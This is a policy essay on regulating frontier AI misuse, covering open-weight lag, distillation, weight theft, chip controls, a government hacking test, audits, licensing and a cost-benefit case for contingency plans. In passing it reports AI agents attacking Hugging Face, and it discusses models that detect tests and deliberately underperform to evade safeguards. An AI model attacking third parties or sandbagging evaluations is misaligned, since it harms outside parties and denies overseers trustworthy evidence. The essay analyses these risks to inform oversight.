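Open weights also help defenders. When OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, Hugging Face asked closed frontier models for help, but their safeguards blocked the requests. It then turned to GLM, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Zhipu AI, according to @IT. Some safety research also requires access to weights, and organizations with confidential data can run an open-weight model without sending anything to its developer. Any rule that delays open-weight releases would also delay these benefits.

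### Training on another model's outputs

A developer can catch up by training its own model on a better model's answers, a technique called distillation. These answers serve as worked examples that would otherwise be expensive to produce. Anyone with an account can collect them, so a company may be selling training data to a competitor without knowing it.

Tom's Hardware reports that many people in the industry believe Chinese laboratories made much of their recent progress through distillation, though several leading ones deny it. In late July 2026, less than a week after Moonshot released Kimi K3, the White House stepped up its accusations of illicit distillation and hinted at sanctions and a ban on American companies using Chinese models. By the end of that week, 235 companies had signed a letter against restricting open models, according to @IT. It's legally uncertain whether copyright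 protects a model's weights, so American developers have mostly complained that distillation breaks their terms of service.

Developers also have technical defences. In October, Anthropic described stronger protections against distillation. Companies also increasingly hide the reasoning their models produce before answering. This reasoning is especially useful for training other models. DeepSeek is reportedly having trouble with these measures.

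Distillation may also transfer dangerous skills less well than ordinary ones. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* suggests distillation as a possible explanation for the model's weakness at hacking. One plausible reason is that closed models refuse many requests for attack code, so their answers contain few examples to learn from. If this is right, safeguards on a closed model stop its own users from causing harm and also slow the spread of hacking skills to models that have no safeguards.

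### Stolen weights

Theft can remove the lag. The estimates above apply to competitors who build their own models. A thief gets the frontier model on the day he copies it, perhaps before the developer has finished the model's safeguards.

Koonin (2026) says in *Regulating AI Development*, a paper for the Hoover Institution, that weights "can be copied in seconds". This is true of small models, but the largest take longer to send over a network. At one byte per parameter, a model the size of Kimi K3 fills 2.8 terabytes. Sending that over a 10-gigabit-per-second connection takes about 37 minutes, and at a hundredth of that speed it takes more than two days. A developer that limits how fast data can leave its servers therefore has a better chance of noticing a theft in progress. This helps less against an employee who can carry away a drive.

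A stolen frontier model is most useful to a government or a well-funded criminal group, because running it takes a lot of hardware. If the thief posts the weights online, as users did with Meta's LLaMA in 2023, the theft has the same effect as an open-weight release.

### Smuggled and rented chips

The United States restricts exports of advanced AI chips to China, partly to slow the training of competing models. Koonin notes that export controls in other fields have failed when buyers routed goods through third countries or learned to make the goods themselves. Chinese developers have also got around the chip controls by renting computing power from data centres elsewhere in Asia, so the chips never had to enter China.

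The Commerce Department recently tightened its rules on such rentals. Tom's Hardware, summarizing reports by Reuters and Bloomberg, writes that Zhipu has allegedly postponed releases because it has less access to advanced chips, and that data centres in the region now have spare capacity. DeepSeek is trying to switch to chips from the Chinese company Huawei. These reports suggest that chip controls can delay a large developer by months, although Zhipu's delay could have other causes and Huawei's chips may eventually make the controls less effective.

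Chip controls are much less effective once a model is public. Training a frontier model may take hundreds of thousands of chips, while running it takes far fewer. Toner considers export controls useless for stopping someone from putting eight chips in a basement, but much more realistic as a way to limit who can build a world-class cluster.

### When an open-weight model might pass Zero Energy

The lag figures make it possible to estimate when a capability now limited to closed models will become available without safeguards. AISI's Zero Energy test is a good example because its result was clear.

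Zero Energy simulates the network of a fictional company that does sensitive commercial research. AISI gave the network realistic protections, including a separate workstation for administrators and software that monitors for attacks. Unlike in earlier tests, it didn't plant a route for the models to find. A model started with network access but no login details, and had to gain control of the computers in the research division. On 1 December 2026, AISI announced that GPT-6.2 Astra had succeeded in all 12 attempts. The fastest took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50, and the median cost was $168. Its predecessor, GPT-6 Astra, succeeded in all 11 attempts that ran to completion, at a median cost of $429, while GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time.

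Twelve successes out of 12 imply, at 95% confidence, a true success rate of at least about 78% under the test's conditions, which helped the models. AISI had switched off the models' safeguards, and no human defenders were watching the network. According to Mathur's *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation*, a configuration mistake also let the models start with more access to internal systems than AISI intended. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) reports that one standard Windows protection was off for technical reasons and that the systems lacked updates from September 2026 onwards. AISI nevertheless called the results "a floor, not a ceiling" (quoted in The Straits Times' *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' British cybersecurity test*) because better tools or a larger budget might have improved them.

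Because the safeguards were off, the result is a better guide to what people could do with a future open-weight model, whose safeguards they could remove themselves. It is a poor guide to what a customer could do with the public version of Astra.

OpenAI released the public version of GPT-6.2 Astra about two weeks before the announcement, according to the Ukrainian news agency UNIAN's *GPT-6.2 Astra від OpenAI розв'язала найскладнішу кіберзадачу за п'ять годин і $50*. But GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI began releasing in early September, could already pass the test, so the earlier date is arguably the right place to start counting. The table adds AISI's measured lags to both dates, along with the nine-month lag that Tom's Hardware mentions. **These dates are extrapolations, not forecasts from any of the sources.**

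| Assumed lag | Counting from GPT-6 Astra | Counting from GPT-6.2 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| 4 months | Early January 2027 | Mid-March 2027 |
| 7 months | Early April 2027 | Mid-June 2027 |
| 9 months | Early June 2027 | Mid-August 2027 |

Peter Haigh of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) reached a similar but less precise conclusion. He expects open models with hacking abilities comparable to Astra's to become available during 2027.

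The extrapolated date could easily be too early. It assumes that open-weight developers will match a sudden jump as quickly as they matched gradual progress. AISI warned in July that its figures could not be used to predict whether they would match even the jumps of that April. Kimi K3's failure on the most severe exploits and the tighter chip rules are both reasons to doubt the assumption.

Haigh thought it possible, "perhaps likely", that the newest models could break into some British company networks on their own, because many are less secure than they should be. But he cautioned that the Zero Energy test doesn't show that a model could evade a capable security team, so passing it wouldn't mean that the model could break into every company.

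### The dispute over denying access

Some people conclude that governments must permanently keep dangerous models away from malicious actors. In 2025, Dan Hendrycks, the director of the Center for AI Safety, made this case with former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and Scale AI founder Alexandr Wang. As Toner describes their paper, they propose tracking advanced chips so that malicious actors don't get them (compute security), protecting the weights of dangerous models from theft (information security), and using safeguards to make models less likely to help with an attack.

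Toner agrees that AI could make catastrophic attacks much easier, that some people would attempt them, and that society can't currently prevent them reliably. But she argues that denying access to dangerous capabilities indefinitely would be both ineffective and invasive. She asks the reader to imagine that the amount of uranium needed for a small nuclear weapon kept falling. Inspectors would start with a few enrichment plants and end up watching anyone with a large plot of land, because ordinary soil contains traces of uranium. Similarly, denying access to a fixed AI capability would eventually require officials to monitor individual computers.

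The spread of open-weight models supports her argument. Preventing theft of weights doesn't stop developers from releasing them, and several of the leading open-weight developers are in China, largely outside the reach of American law. Permanently denying people access to dangerous capabilities would require these developers' cooperation or a way to stop people everywhere from downloading and running their models.

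But Toner's own strategy looks harder now than it might have when she wrote. She says that advocates of nonproliferation, when pressed, often want open releases delayed by only a year or two, which isn't so different from her own view. Open models' measured lag in hacking is now about half a year. If a country needs two years to secure its hospitals and power stations, a six-month buffer isn't enough.

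She concedes that her approach might fail. She is pessimistic about society's chances if AI advances very quickly and several new threats arrive together, and even a single threat could arrive before defenders are ready. She also limits her argument to misuse and is much less confident that people could adapt to a loss of control. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang don't claim that denying access to terrorists would settle the competition between great powers, which they address separately.

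### Koonin's limits on regulating development

Koonin, a physicist and former under secretary in the US Department of Energy, doubts that governments can control the development of capable AI at all. He gives three reasons.

International limits on AI would be harder to maintain than limits on nuclear weapons for three reasons. First, compliance would be harder to verify. Nuclear inspectors can look for enrichment plants and radioactive material, but a data centre training a dangerous model looks much like one forecasting the weather. Second, countries tend to keep agreements only when they give up little by doing so, and a country that gave up advanced AI would lose both military and economic power. Third, AI has many good uses, so doctors, farmers and programmers would press their governments to drop the restrictions, whereas few people outside the military had a personal stake in nuclear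 weapons.

Koonin's argument that AI development is hard to verify is weaker for frontier models than he suggests. His example is a model with 70 billion parameters on rented computers, but Kimi K3 is 40 times that size. According to Woodward and Rogoyski, two countries control about 90% of the computing power used to develop and run frontier systems, so inspectors would at least know where to start. Koonin seems right about any fixed level of capability, because each year a smaller and less conspicuous project can reach it.

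Koonin also concedes a lot to supporters of regulation. He would require American developers to keep detailed records of dangerous capabilities and incidents for a government body to inspect, and he thinks officials should be able to demand fixes. He supports narrow international agreements on matters such as AI-assisted design of biological weapons. But he rejects the claim that domestic rules can control what the rest of the world builds, and he warns that slowing only Western developers would give the lead to countries with less accountability.

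### The value of a few months

Delaying the release of weights avoids part of Koonin's objection, because a company can keep improving its models while it waits to publish them. The delay is useful if defenders get access to the new capability first, since they can use a frontier model to find and fix flaws in their own software before attackers have anything comparable. AISI describes the present lag as a window for defenders to do this.

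How much a delay helps depends on how fast defenders fix flaws. Suppose a new model can find 1,000 serious flaws in widely used software, and defenders fix 15% of the remaining ones each month. If an equally capable open-weight model becomes available after four months, 522 flaws are left for an attacker to find with it. If it takes seven months, 321 are left, more than a third fewer. If defenders fix only 2% a month, the same three extra months reduce the number from 922 to 868, or about 6%.

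## Ways to make regulation more reliable

Better rules can make the newest models harder to misuse and delay the arrival of equally capable models without safeguards, though they can't recall a model that people have already downloaded.

The Carnegie Endowment report by Ziosi and her colleagues describes "trust but verify" as a division of labour. Companies, which have most of the technical expertise, design their own safety practices and disclose the evidence behind them, and government bodies check the companies' claims. SB 53 does much more to require disclosure than to provide for checking. The report also identifies choices that California still has to make, including which companies to cover, how detailed their frameworks should be, and how to sort incident reports by urgency. Detail matters because verifiers can't check a company against a vague framework, and sorting matters because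 a report of stolen model weights may otherwise wait for weeks.

### Independent verification

Outside checks mainly address the problem of unenforced rules. They can also expose safeguards that don't work, if the verifier tests the model in addition to reading the company's documents.

Governor Newsom signed two California laws on independent AI oversight in September 2026. Random Lengths News' *California Strengthens Nation-Leading AI Safety Standards* (2026) reports that AB 1405 creates a state registry of AI auditors, and SB 813 sets up a framework for "independent verification organizations" that assess models for safety. In the version of SB 813 that the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection analysed, an ordinary auditor would check whether a model meets legal requirements, while a verification organization could also judge whether it goes well beyond them. Asianet Newsable's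 *California Governor Gavin Newsom Moves To Push Independent Oversight* reports that the state has until 1 May 2027 to publish criteria for these organizations and until 1 December to complete key work on the registry. But California doesn't yet require frontier developers to have their safety filings verified.

Tam's *United States* describes the yearly audits that Illinois will require from 2028 as compliance audits. This is a significant limit, because a company that promises little in its framework could keep every promise and pass its audit with weak safeguards.

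An auditor's independence depends on who chooses it, who pays it and what it is allowed to see. Rif Saurous of METR told a California Senate hearing that auditors are "under soft pressure to maintain good relationships" with AI companies, according to CalMatters' *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases*. A draft bill that Anthropic circulated in Congress would let companies pay their evaluators as long as the payment didn't depend on the result, according to CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers*. But a company could still decline to rehire an evaluator that wrote a harsh report. If an auditor charges $2 million a year and expects to keep a client for ten more years, a report that raises the chance of losing that client by 20 percentage points would cost the auditor about $4 million in expected revenue.

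The experts who advised Newsom suggested a stronger arrangement in the recommendations he released on 18 November 2026. California would license verifiers, revoke the licences of those that lacked independence or expertise, and consider having officials assign them to companies. If officials assigned them, companies would still pay the verifiers but would no longer choose them.

*Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) argues that even the best outside assessments of AI companies lack features standard in older industries, such as extensive use of non-public information. It proposes four levels of assurance, from an audit of one system over a limited time to continuous verification that can withstand deception. UA.News' *California proposes emergency shutdowns of dangerous AI models* reports that the California recommendations would give verifiers sufficient access to models and have them share their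 unredacted findings with the state. Officials would then no longer depend on documents that companies had redacted.

### Evaluators inside the company

The advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, which criticized SB 53's lack of verification, imagines a year of closer supervision in *The Frontier Scenario*. In it, a team of 10 to 12 federal examiners works permanently at a fictional developer called Unicorn AI, much as Federal Reserve supervisors do at the largest banks. The examiners read the company's internal test results and its records of who raised which concerns. If a safety test that used to take six weeks now takes two, they ask why.

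Different officials test the models. Unicorn gives 45 days' notice before it uses a new model internally. Specialists then have 30 days to examine a version without safeguards, using tests the company has never seen. They find that the model is better at hacking than Unicorn concluded. The company has seven days to respond with a plan, and its own framework bars it from using the model until it has made the fixes.

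The story is invented, so it can't show that such a system would work, but the system has two sensible features. Testing models before internal use would cover those that a company never sells. A separate team with its own tests would provide the kind of independent second argument that Ord and colleagues recommend.

### Confidential reports of near misses

American aviation has had a system for learning from near misses since 1976. Pilots, air traffic controllers and others can report mistakes in confidence to NASA, which has no power to punish them. NASA removes the names, looks for patterns and warns the industry about hazards. In return, the Federal Aviation Administration generally doesn't penalize someone for an unintentional violation if they reported it within ten days. The protection doesn't cover accidents or crimes.

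In 2025, *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* recommended mandatory reports from developers, voluntary reports from users and a government-run reporting system similar to those in aviation and healthcare, according to Mondaq's *California AI Policy Report Outlines Proposed Comprehensive Regulatory Framework*.

Suppose an engineer discovers that a customer has used a universal jailbreak to get advice about a weapon, and the company bans him before he acts on it. Under a reporting system for misuse, the engineer could report the case to an office separate from the attorney general's. That office would check whether the same method works on other companies' models and warn the companies at risk. The company would be protected for honestly reporting a failed safeguard, but not for hiding a theft or knowingly ignoring its own framework.

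Confidentiality would be harder to maintain than in aviation. There are only a handful of frontier developers, so removing a company's name from a report may not hide its identity. Attackers could also use a jailbreak report as instructions, so the office would have to limit who received the details.

The most serious cases would still need mandatory reporting. The California recommendations would shorten the deadline for reporting critical safety incidents from 15 days to 48 hours, cover more kinds of incidents, and extend whistleblower protection to contractors and former employees. In his September order, Newsom had asked in particular about "a range of loss-of-control incidents", according to CalMatters' *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans* (2026). To help prevent misuse, the wider definition of an incident would also have to include stolen weights and failed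 attacks.

OpenAI's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) proposes that developers report unauthorized access to sensitive weights. It does not mention waiting until someone is injured, but it limits the duty to incidents involving deployed models. It also calls for legal certainty that would let developers share threat intelligence, which could help with an attacker who moves from one company's chatbot to another's.

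### Minimum safeguards for every provider

Verification makes the model with the weakest safeguards safer only if someone decides how strong those safeguards must be. A regulator could set a required test result for each type of harm. For instance, any model that could seriously help with a biological attack would have to pass the biology test before its provider sold access, and again after significant changes. Less capable models would be exempt.

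The benefit could be large. In the earlier example of four equally capable models, if the weakest one stopped 95% of attackers instead of 50%, an attacker who tried all four would succeed about 5% of the time, down from 50%.

In a September letter to the Senate, Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) and other groups asked for the government, not AI companies, to set binding safety standards. The California recommendations would have the state set a baseline, which licensed verifiers would turn into test procedures. In the Unicorn story, the regulator also updates the minimum as it learns. It requires every company to use a better method of testing for hacking ability, which Unicorn had adopted reluctantly, and gives companies 60 days to revise their frameworks.

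If a standard prescribed one defence, a jailbreak that defeated it would work on every model that complied. It seems safer to require a result and let companies reach it in different ways. Even then, developers might train their models to pass the official test, so the regulator would have to keep changing the questions.

### Approval before release

A licensing system would bar developers from releasing a model until officials agreed it was safe enough. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would create one for advanced models, according to *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026). An earlier bill by Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal would require developers to have the Department of Energy test any model trained with more than 10²⁶ operations before releasing it. Developers would also have to hand over their code, training data and weights on request, according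 to Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI*.

Representative Pramila Jayapal would license companies as well as systems. Her framework would require AI companies worth at least $1 billion to get a charter from Congress, and smaller ones to get a charter from a new federal authority. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Pramila Jayapal Pitches Bank-Style Federal Charters for AI Companies* (2026) notes that the framework doesn't define "AI company". A threshold based on valuation would at least cover a well-funded developer with no revenue, which SB 53's revenue test misses.

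OpenAI supports mandatory federal evaluation but opposes letting evaluators block a release. Under its proposal, a developer could release a model if the evaluators missed their deadline for lack of staff or hardware. If 12 developers each submitted six models or major updates a year, and each evaluation took one team 30 days, the government would need six teams working without a break. With only three teams, about half the models would be released without a completed evaluation under OpenAI's proposal, or wait in a growing queue under strict licensing. A deadline that evaluators can extend for a stated reason, as in the Unicorn story, is a reasonable compromise.

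Licensing is most useful when a company obeys the rules but has poor safeguards, because an outside reviewer judges the safeguards before customers get the model. It does little to stop a developer that evades the law altogether, or a thief who steals the weights while the application is pending.

### Liability and insurance

Courts can hold companies responsible for failures that no regulator anticipated. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) reports that Senate negotiators wanted to impose a duty of care on AI companies, which generally means a legal obligation to take reasonable precautions against foreseeable harm. A company could then be liable even if it had followed every specific rule.

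The incentive weakens when the possible damage exceeds what the company can pay. Suppose better safeguards would cost $100 million a year and reduce the yearly chance of a $500 billion disaster by 0.1 percentage points. Society would avoid $500 million a year in expected harm, so the safeguards are worth buying. But a company with $50 billion in assets can't lose more than that. Its expected loss would fall by only $50 million a year, so a company that cared only about money would skip the safeguards.

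Misuse also complicates a lawsuit, because the attacker chose to commit the crime and the victim would have to show that the model's help mattered. The SAFE AI Act, a draft bill in the House of Representatives, includes what Hashim and colleagues call an ambitious liability regime, but that regime concerns unintended actions that models take against third parties. It therefore fits the attack on Hugging Face better than a case in which a criminal instructed the model.

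Compulsory insurance could add another inspector, because an insurer that expects to pay for failures has a reason to check safeguards and charge more for weak ones. However, insurers usually set prices from past losses, and there is almost no record of losses from catastrophic misuse of AI. Insurance therefore seems more promising for ordinary cyberattacks than for a pandemic.

### Chips, cloud customers and other countries

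Tracking the location of AI chips would help regulators deal with developers who evade the rules or work where the rules don't apply. A server at a known location can establish roughly where a chip is by sending it a coded message and timing the reply. Signals in optical fibre travel about 200 kilometres per millisecond, so a reply that arrives within 10 milliseconds must have come from less than 1,000 kilometres away. A chip in Beijing couldn't appear to be in Singapore, because a message from a server in Singapore would take about 45 milliseconds to reach Beijing and return.

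A chip's location doesn't reveal who is using it, however. Megaspeed, a Singapore data-centre company and major Nvidia customer, faces allegations that it helped provide restricted chips to China (Lau, Frame and colleagues, *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, 2026). In November, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, urged Congress to pass three bills on chips and chipmaking equipment and to block China's remote access to data centres (The National, *Anthropic's Dario Amodei calls for AI guardrails and delays Claude update*, 2026).

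To block remote access, cloud companies would have to verify a customer's identity and owners before renting out a large cluster, then report any use that looked like training a frontier model. Such training is hard to hide because it occupies many chips for a long time. At 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations per second per chip, 10,000 chips would need about 290 days to perform 10²⁶ operations. A customer could split the work among several providers, so the providers would have to compare records. Running a finished model would be easier to disguise as ordinary business.

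International agreement could extend these checks to developers abroad. OpenAI suggests that the network of government AI safety institutes could develop shared tests and help governments judge whether others are applying agreed safeguards. A narrow agreement on misuse might be easier to reach than a limit on AI development. China and the United States both have reason to fear bioterrorism, and neither would give up much by testing open-weight models for biological danger before release. But each would have to trust the other's tests or let in the other's inspectors, and a shared test could reveal what a government knows about weapons.

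### The main proposals in December 2026

| Proposal | Who would test models | Binding safety standards | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| California recommendations | Licensed private verifiers | Yes, set by the state | Advisory; legislature due back on 7 December |
| SAFE AI Act | Government evaluators inside companies | Yes, set by the federal government | Discussion draft with sponsors from both parties |
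| FRONTIER Act, revised | Private verification organizations | No federal ones | Introduced in July; revised outline published on 19 November |
| MONITOR Act | Private verification organizations | Federal approval before release | Introduced by Senator Schiff |

The FRONTIER Act would require frontier developers to write plans for severe risks, report safety incidents and accept review by outside verifiers (Saxena, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*, 2026). A new under secretary of commerce would license the verifiers (WLRN, *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?*, 2026). The July version of the bill set penalties of up to $1 million per violation per day (Office of Congresswoman Lori Trahan, *FRONTIER Act Section by Section*, 2026). A violation that lasted a year could cost $365 million, far more than the penalty for a single violation of SB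 53.

That version would also have stopped states from adding certain duties of their own. Trahan's November revision would let stronger state laws remain in force, but she had not released the full text by 29 November, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026).

Representatives Jacobs, Maloy and Beyer announced their outline of the SAFE AI Act on the same day (Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation*, 2026). Hashim and colleagues consider the act the strongest of the three federal bills, but most of its measures would take effect only after 18 months.

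California may act sooner, since its incoming governor, Xavier Becerra, has promised to follow through on the recommendations. In *California has a solid plan to stop rogue AI*, Wiblin says a court challenge threatens them more than Congress does. All the proposals in the table also include some power to halt or block a model.

### Rules written by the companies they govern

Regulatory capture occurs when an industry gains so much influence over its regulator that the rules serve the industry. OpenAI and Anthropic have both proposed legislation that would regulate them. Hashim (2026) argues in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach* that Anthropic's draft put its business interests ahead of safety and might make it legally harder to stop a dangerous release than it is today. Under the draft, the Commerce Department would have to ask a judge to halt a model, and no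 other federal agency could suspend one.

Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI, a think tank, called the same draft "pretty reasonable" and said it was more than other leading developers had done, though weaker than the FRONTIER Act. Anthropic's position has also moved, and by the end of November Amodei was proposing independent testing and government authority to block unsafe models, according to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown*.

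Letting companies give advice while officials set the standards and choose the verifiers is a better protection against industry influence than excluding the companies, whose staff know the most about the models. The July version of the FRONTIER Act would also require the Government Accountability Office to report every year on whether verifiers were independent of the industry. Embedded examiners need similar scrutiny, and rotating them would help, because people who work beside a company's staff for years may start to see problems as the company does.

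### One licensing body or several verifiers

Dean Ball, a policy writer who advised on the Carnegie report and now works at OpenAI, proposed an alternative to a central licensing body in *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025). The government would authorize private organizations to certify developers that opt in. Certified developers would be protected from lawsuits over their customers' misuse.

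There is a good case for having several verifiers instead of a single licensing body, which can impose the same mistake on a whole industry and which a government could use to punish a company for political reasons. Competing verifiers can also try different methods. But developers may pick the most lenient verifier, and protection from lawsuits would weaken the incentive to prevent misuse. California's recommendations keep several verifiers but make it harder for developers to choose a lenient one, because the state would set the baseline and might assign verifiers to developers.

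### Scarce experts and models that recognize tests

Any of these systems would need people who could earn much more at an AI company. If each of 12 developers had a resident team like Unicorn's, the government would need 120 to 144 examiners. At an assumed $500,000 each, they would cost $60–72 million a year. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the federal body that tests AI models, has an appropriation of $15 million. The *Trahan Obernolte AI Framework FAQ* (2026), from Congresswoman Lori Trahan's office, describes a proposal to authorize $100 million a year and allow salaries above the normal federal scale. That would pay for the examiners but leave only $28–40 million for testing and everything else. Private verifiers could share the work, but they would recruit from the same small group of experts.

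A model may detect that it is being tested and behave differently, for example by doing badly on questions about pathogens that it could answer well for a customer. Officials would then conclude that it needed only light safeguards. More money would not solve this problem, which could make audits, minimum standards and licences all fail for the same reason.

Evaluators can make tests look more like ordinary use, give the model extra training to bring out hidden abilities, and compare its test results with its behaviour in actual use. Embedded staff are well placed to make that comparison. These methods make deception harder, but a good result would still not prove that the model lacks a dangerous ability.

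### Capabilities that are already public

None of these reforms removes a capability that is already public. An auditor can inspect the company that published a model but not every computer that holds a copy. The old version keeps working even if officials refuse a licence for the next one or a court orders the developer to pay damages. Cloud identity checks come closest, but they only restrict access to hardware, and they stop working once people can run the model at home.

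The SAFE AI Act's timetable shows how much delay matters. Most of its measures would take effect 18 months after the bill passed. If open-weight models keep trailing closed ones in hacking by four to seven months, the public would have open-weight models that hack as well as the best closed model did at passage, 11 to 14 months before those measures took effect.

The ratings below are judgements, not measurements.

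| Reform | Not covered | Not enforced | Evaded | Obeyed but ineffective | Capability already public |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independent audits and embedded evaluators | Little | Strong | Some | Strong if they test models | None |
| Near-miss reporting | Little | Some | Some | Strong | None |
| Minimum safeguards for every provider | Some | Little | Some | Strong | None |
| Approval before release | Some | Strong | Little | Strong | None |
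| Liability and insurance | Some | Some | Little | Some | None |
| Chip tracking and cloud identity checks | Some | Some | Strong | Little | None, apart from limiting access to hardware |
| International agreement | Strong if major developers' countries join | Some | Some | Little | None |

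## Whether planning for failure is worth the cost

Even with all of these reforms, some chance of catastrophic misuse would remain. Governments therefore have to decide how much to spend on a contingency plan, with no record of past AI catastrophes to base the decision on.

### The expected-value case

Let p be the probability that regulation fails in a given year and a catastrophe follows, L the loss it causes, and r the fraction of that loss that a plan would avert. The plan is then worth up to this much a year:

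p × L × r

If p is 0.1%, L is $10 trillion and r is 20%, the answer is $2 billion. All three inputs are illustrative. A loss of $10 trillion equals 10 million deaths valued at $1 million each, which is well below the value that US agencies place on a life. For comparison, *Breaking the deadlock on AI governance*, a paper by Wilkinson, Krasodomski and colleagues (2026) for the London think tank Chatham House, cites an estimate of 19.2–36.3 million excess deaths in the COVID-19 pandemic.

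| Case | p | L | r | Value of the plan per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 0.1% | $10 trillion | 20% | $2 billion |
| Failure ten times less likely | 0.01% | $10 trillion | 20% | $200 million |
| Failure ten times more likely | 1% | $10 trillion | 20% | $20 billion |
| Smaller loss | 0.1% | $1 trillion | 20% | $200 million |
| Less effective plan | 0.1% | $10 trillion | 5% | $500 million |
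| All inputs low | 0.01% | $1 trillion | 5% | $5 million |
| Higher probability and a better plan | 1% | $10 trillion | 50% | $50 billion |

The last two rows differ by a factor of 10,000, so the formula can't produce a precise budget. It is more useful for finding how high p must be to justify a plan's cost. A plan that costs $100 million a year and averts 20% of the loss from a $10 trillion catastrophe is worth buying if p is above 1 in 20,000. A government doesn't need to know p exactly to decide whether it is higher than that.

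Low estimates of p from some experts don't cancel out high estimates from others. Suppose a minister thinks p is equally likely to be 1% or 0.01%. The average is about 0.5%, which makes the plan worth about $10 billion a year. Nearly all of that value comes from the chance that p is 1%.

### Evidence about the probability

A biological attack is probably the most plausible way for misuse to cause a loss this large, but successful ones are extremely rare. Transformer's *How worried should we be about AI biorisk?* explains that the few people who want to commit such an attack seldom have the expertise and resources for it. Dario Amodei of Anthropic fears that AI will give malicious but otherwise average people the missing skill. Much of the uncertainty about p therefore comes from not knowing whether AI advice leads to success in a laboratory.

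In early 2025, OpenAI's o3 model outperformed 94% of virology experts on troubleshooting questions in their own specialties, according to METR (2026). *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports a randomized trial, run that summer, of how much such models help beginners at a laboratory bench. The trial gave 153 people with little laboratory experience, mostly undergraduates, eight weeks to attempt five tasks that together resemble the process of making a virus from its genetic sequence. All of them could use the internet, and half could also use the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with the safety classifiers off. Nobody received a protocol or any training in the techniques.

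Four of the 77 people with AI (5.2%) completed the three core tasks, compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6%). The difference is far too small to suggest that AI made people worse, but the result doesn't show that AI was useless either. With so few successes, "one or two lucky participants can swing the result", as the trial's organizers wrote in Active Site's *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?* They had planned for success rates of about 19% without AI and 40% with it. At the actual rates, the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success.

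The AI group did better on less demanding measures. About 69% of its members grew cells successfully, compared with 55% of the others, and the group reached that point about six days sooner. It also did better at 21 of the 22 steps the researchers tracked. Hong and colleagues pooled the results after the trial and estimated that AI made success at a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a 95% range from 0.74 to 2.62. If p rose in the same proportion, it would go from 0.1% to 0.14%, and the plan would be worth $2.8 billion a year. At the top of the range, p would be 0.26% and the plan would be worth $5.2 billion a year. Both increases are modest compared with the disagreement about p itself.

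The effect was small partly because the models made mistakes. SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit, and the think tank RAND studied the participants' conversations and found that the models often gave incorrect advice, according to Homeland Security Newswire's *Our Picks*. Participants also rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model, and 40% of the AI group never uploaded an image for a model to examine. Better models and more experienced users could remove some of these limits. But the trial gave participants a working laboratory and the materials, which a real attacker would have to obtain.

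AI had a much larger effect on work that people could do entirely on a computer. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) found that novices with AI were 4.16 times as accurate as novices with only the internet. The novices with AI also beat experts on three of the four tests with expert scores. The study had only 57 participants, and answering a question about a failed experiment is easier than fixing the experiment. But the models often scored higher alone than the novices did with their help, so the novices weren't getting the most out of the models.

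Both studies used models from 2025, and developers describe some of the newer ones as more dangerous. Anthropic calls the help that Claude Sonnet 5 would give to people who couldn't otherwise develop such weapons "limited", although it is less certain about people who already have expertise. But it wrote that the more capable Claude Mythos 5, without safeguards, "can significantly uplift well-resourced threat actors". Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos 5.1, published in September, concludes that the model could meaningfully help someone with a basic technical background make a known weapon. The company judged, with some uncertainty, that the model couldn't replace the rare experts needed to develop a new one. According to Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2*, only vetted organizations can use the latest version.

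A developer's judgement is weaker evidence than a randomized trial. The company may want its model to sound powerful, but it may also want to avoid the restrictions that follow from calling a model dangerous. MCNAIR's review of Anthropic's public evidence on new weapons found that the newest automated test dated from May, before Mythos 5.1 existed. Nobody appears to have repeated the laboratory trial with 2026 models, so the best available experiment used models that are now far behind the frontier.

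### Fat-tailed losses

The formula uses a single value for L, but catastrophes vary in size. Suppose an attack that costs $10 billion has a 10% chance of happening each year, and each tenfold increase in size makes an attack less likely by a constant factor. The table shows how much each size adds to the expected yearly loss.

| Size of loss | If probability falls 100-fold at each step | If it falls 10-fold | If it falls 5-fold |
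|---|---|---|---|
| $10 billion | $1 billion | $1 billion | $1 billion |
| $100 billion | $100 million | $1 billion | $2 billion |
| $1 trillion | $10 million | $1 billion | $4 billion |
| $10 trillion | $1 million | $1 billion | $8 billion |

A distribution has a fatter tail when probability falls more slowly as losses grow. In the right-hand column, more than half of the expected loss comes from the rarest event. A plan that capped every loss at $1 trillion would remove 48% of the expected loss in that column but less than 0.1% in the left-hand one. Fat tails therefore strengthen the case for measures that limit how bad a disaster can get. However, observed losses could look the same under either column for decades, because the columns differ mainly in events that have not happened yet.

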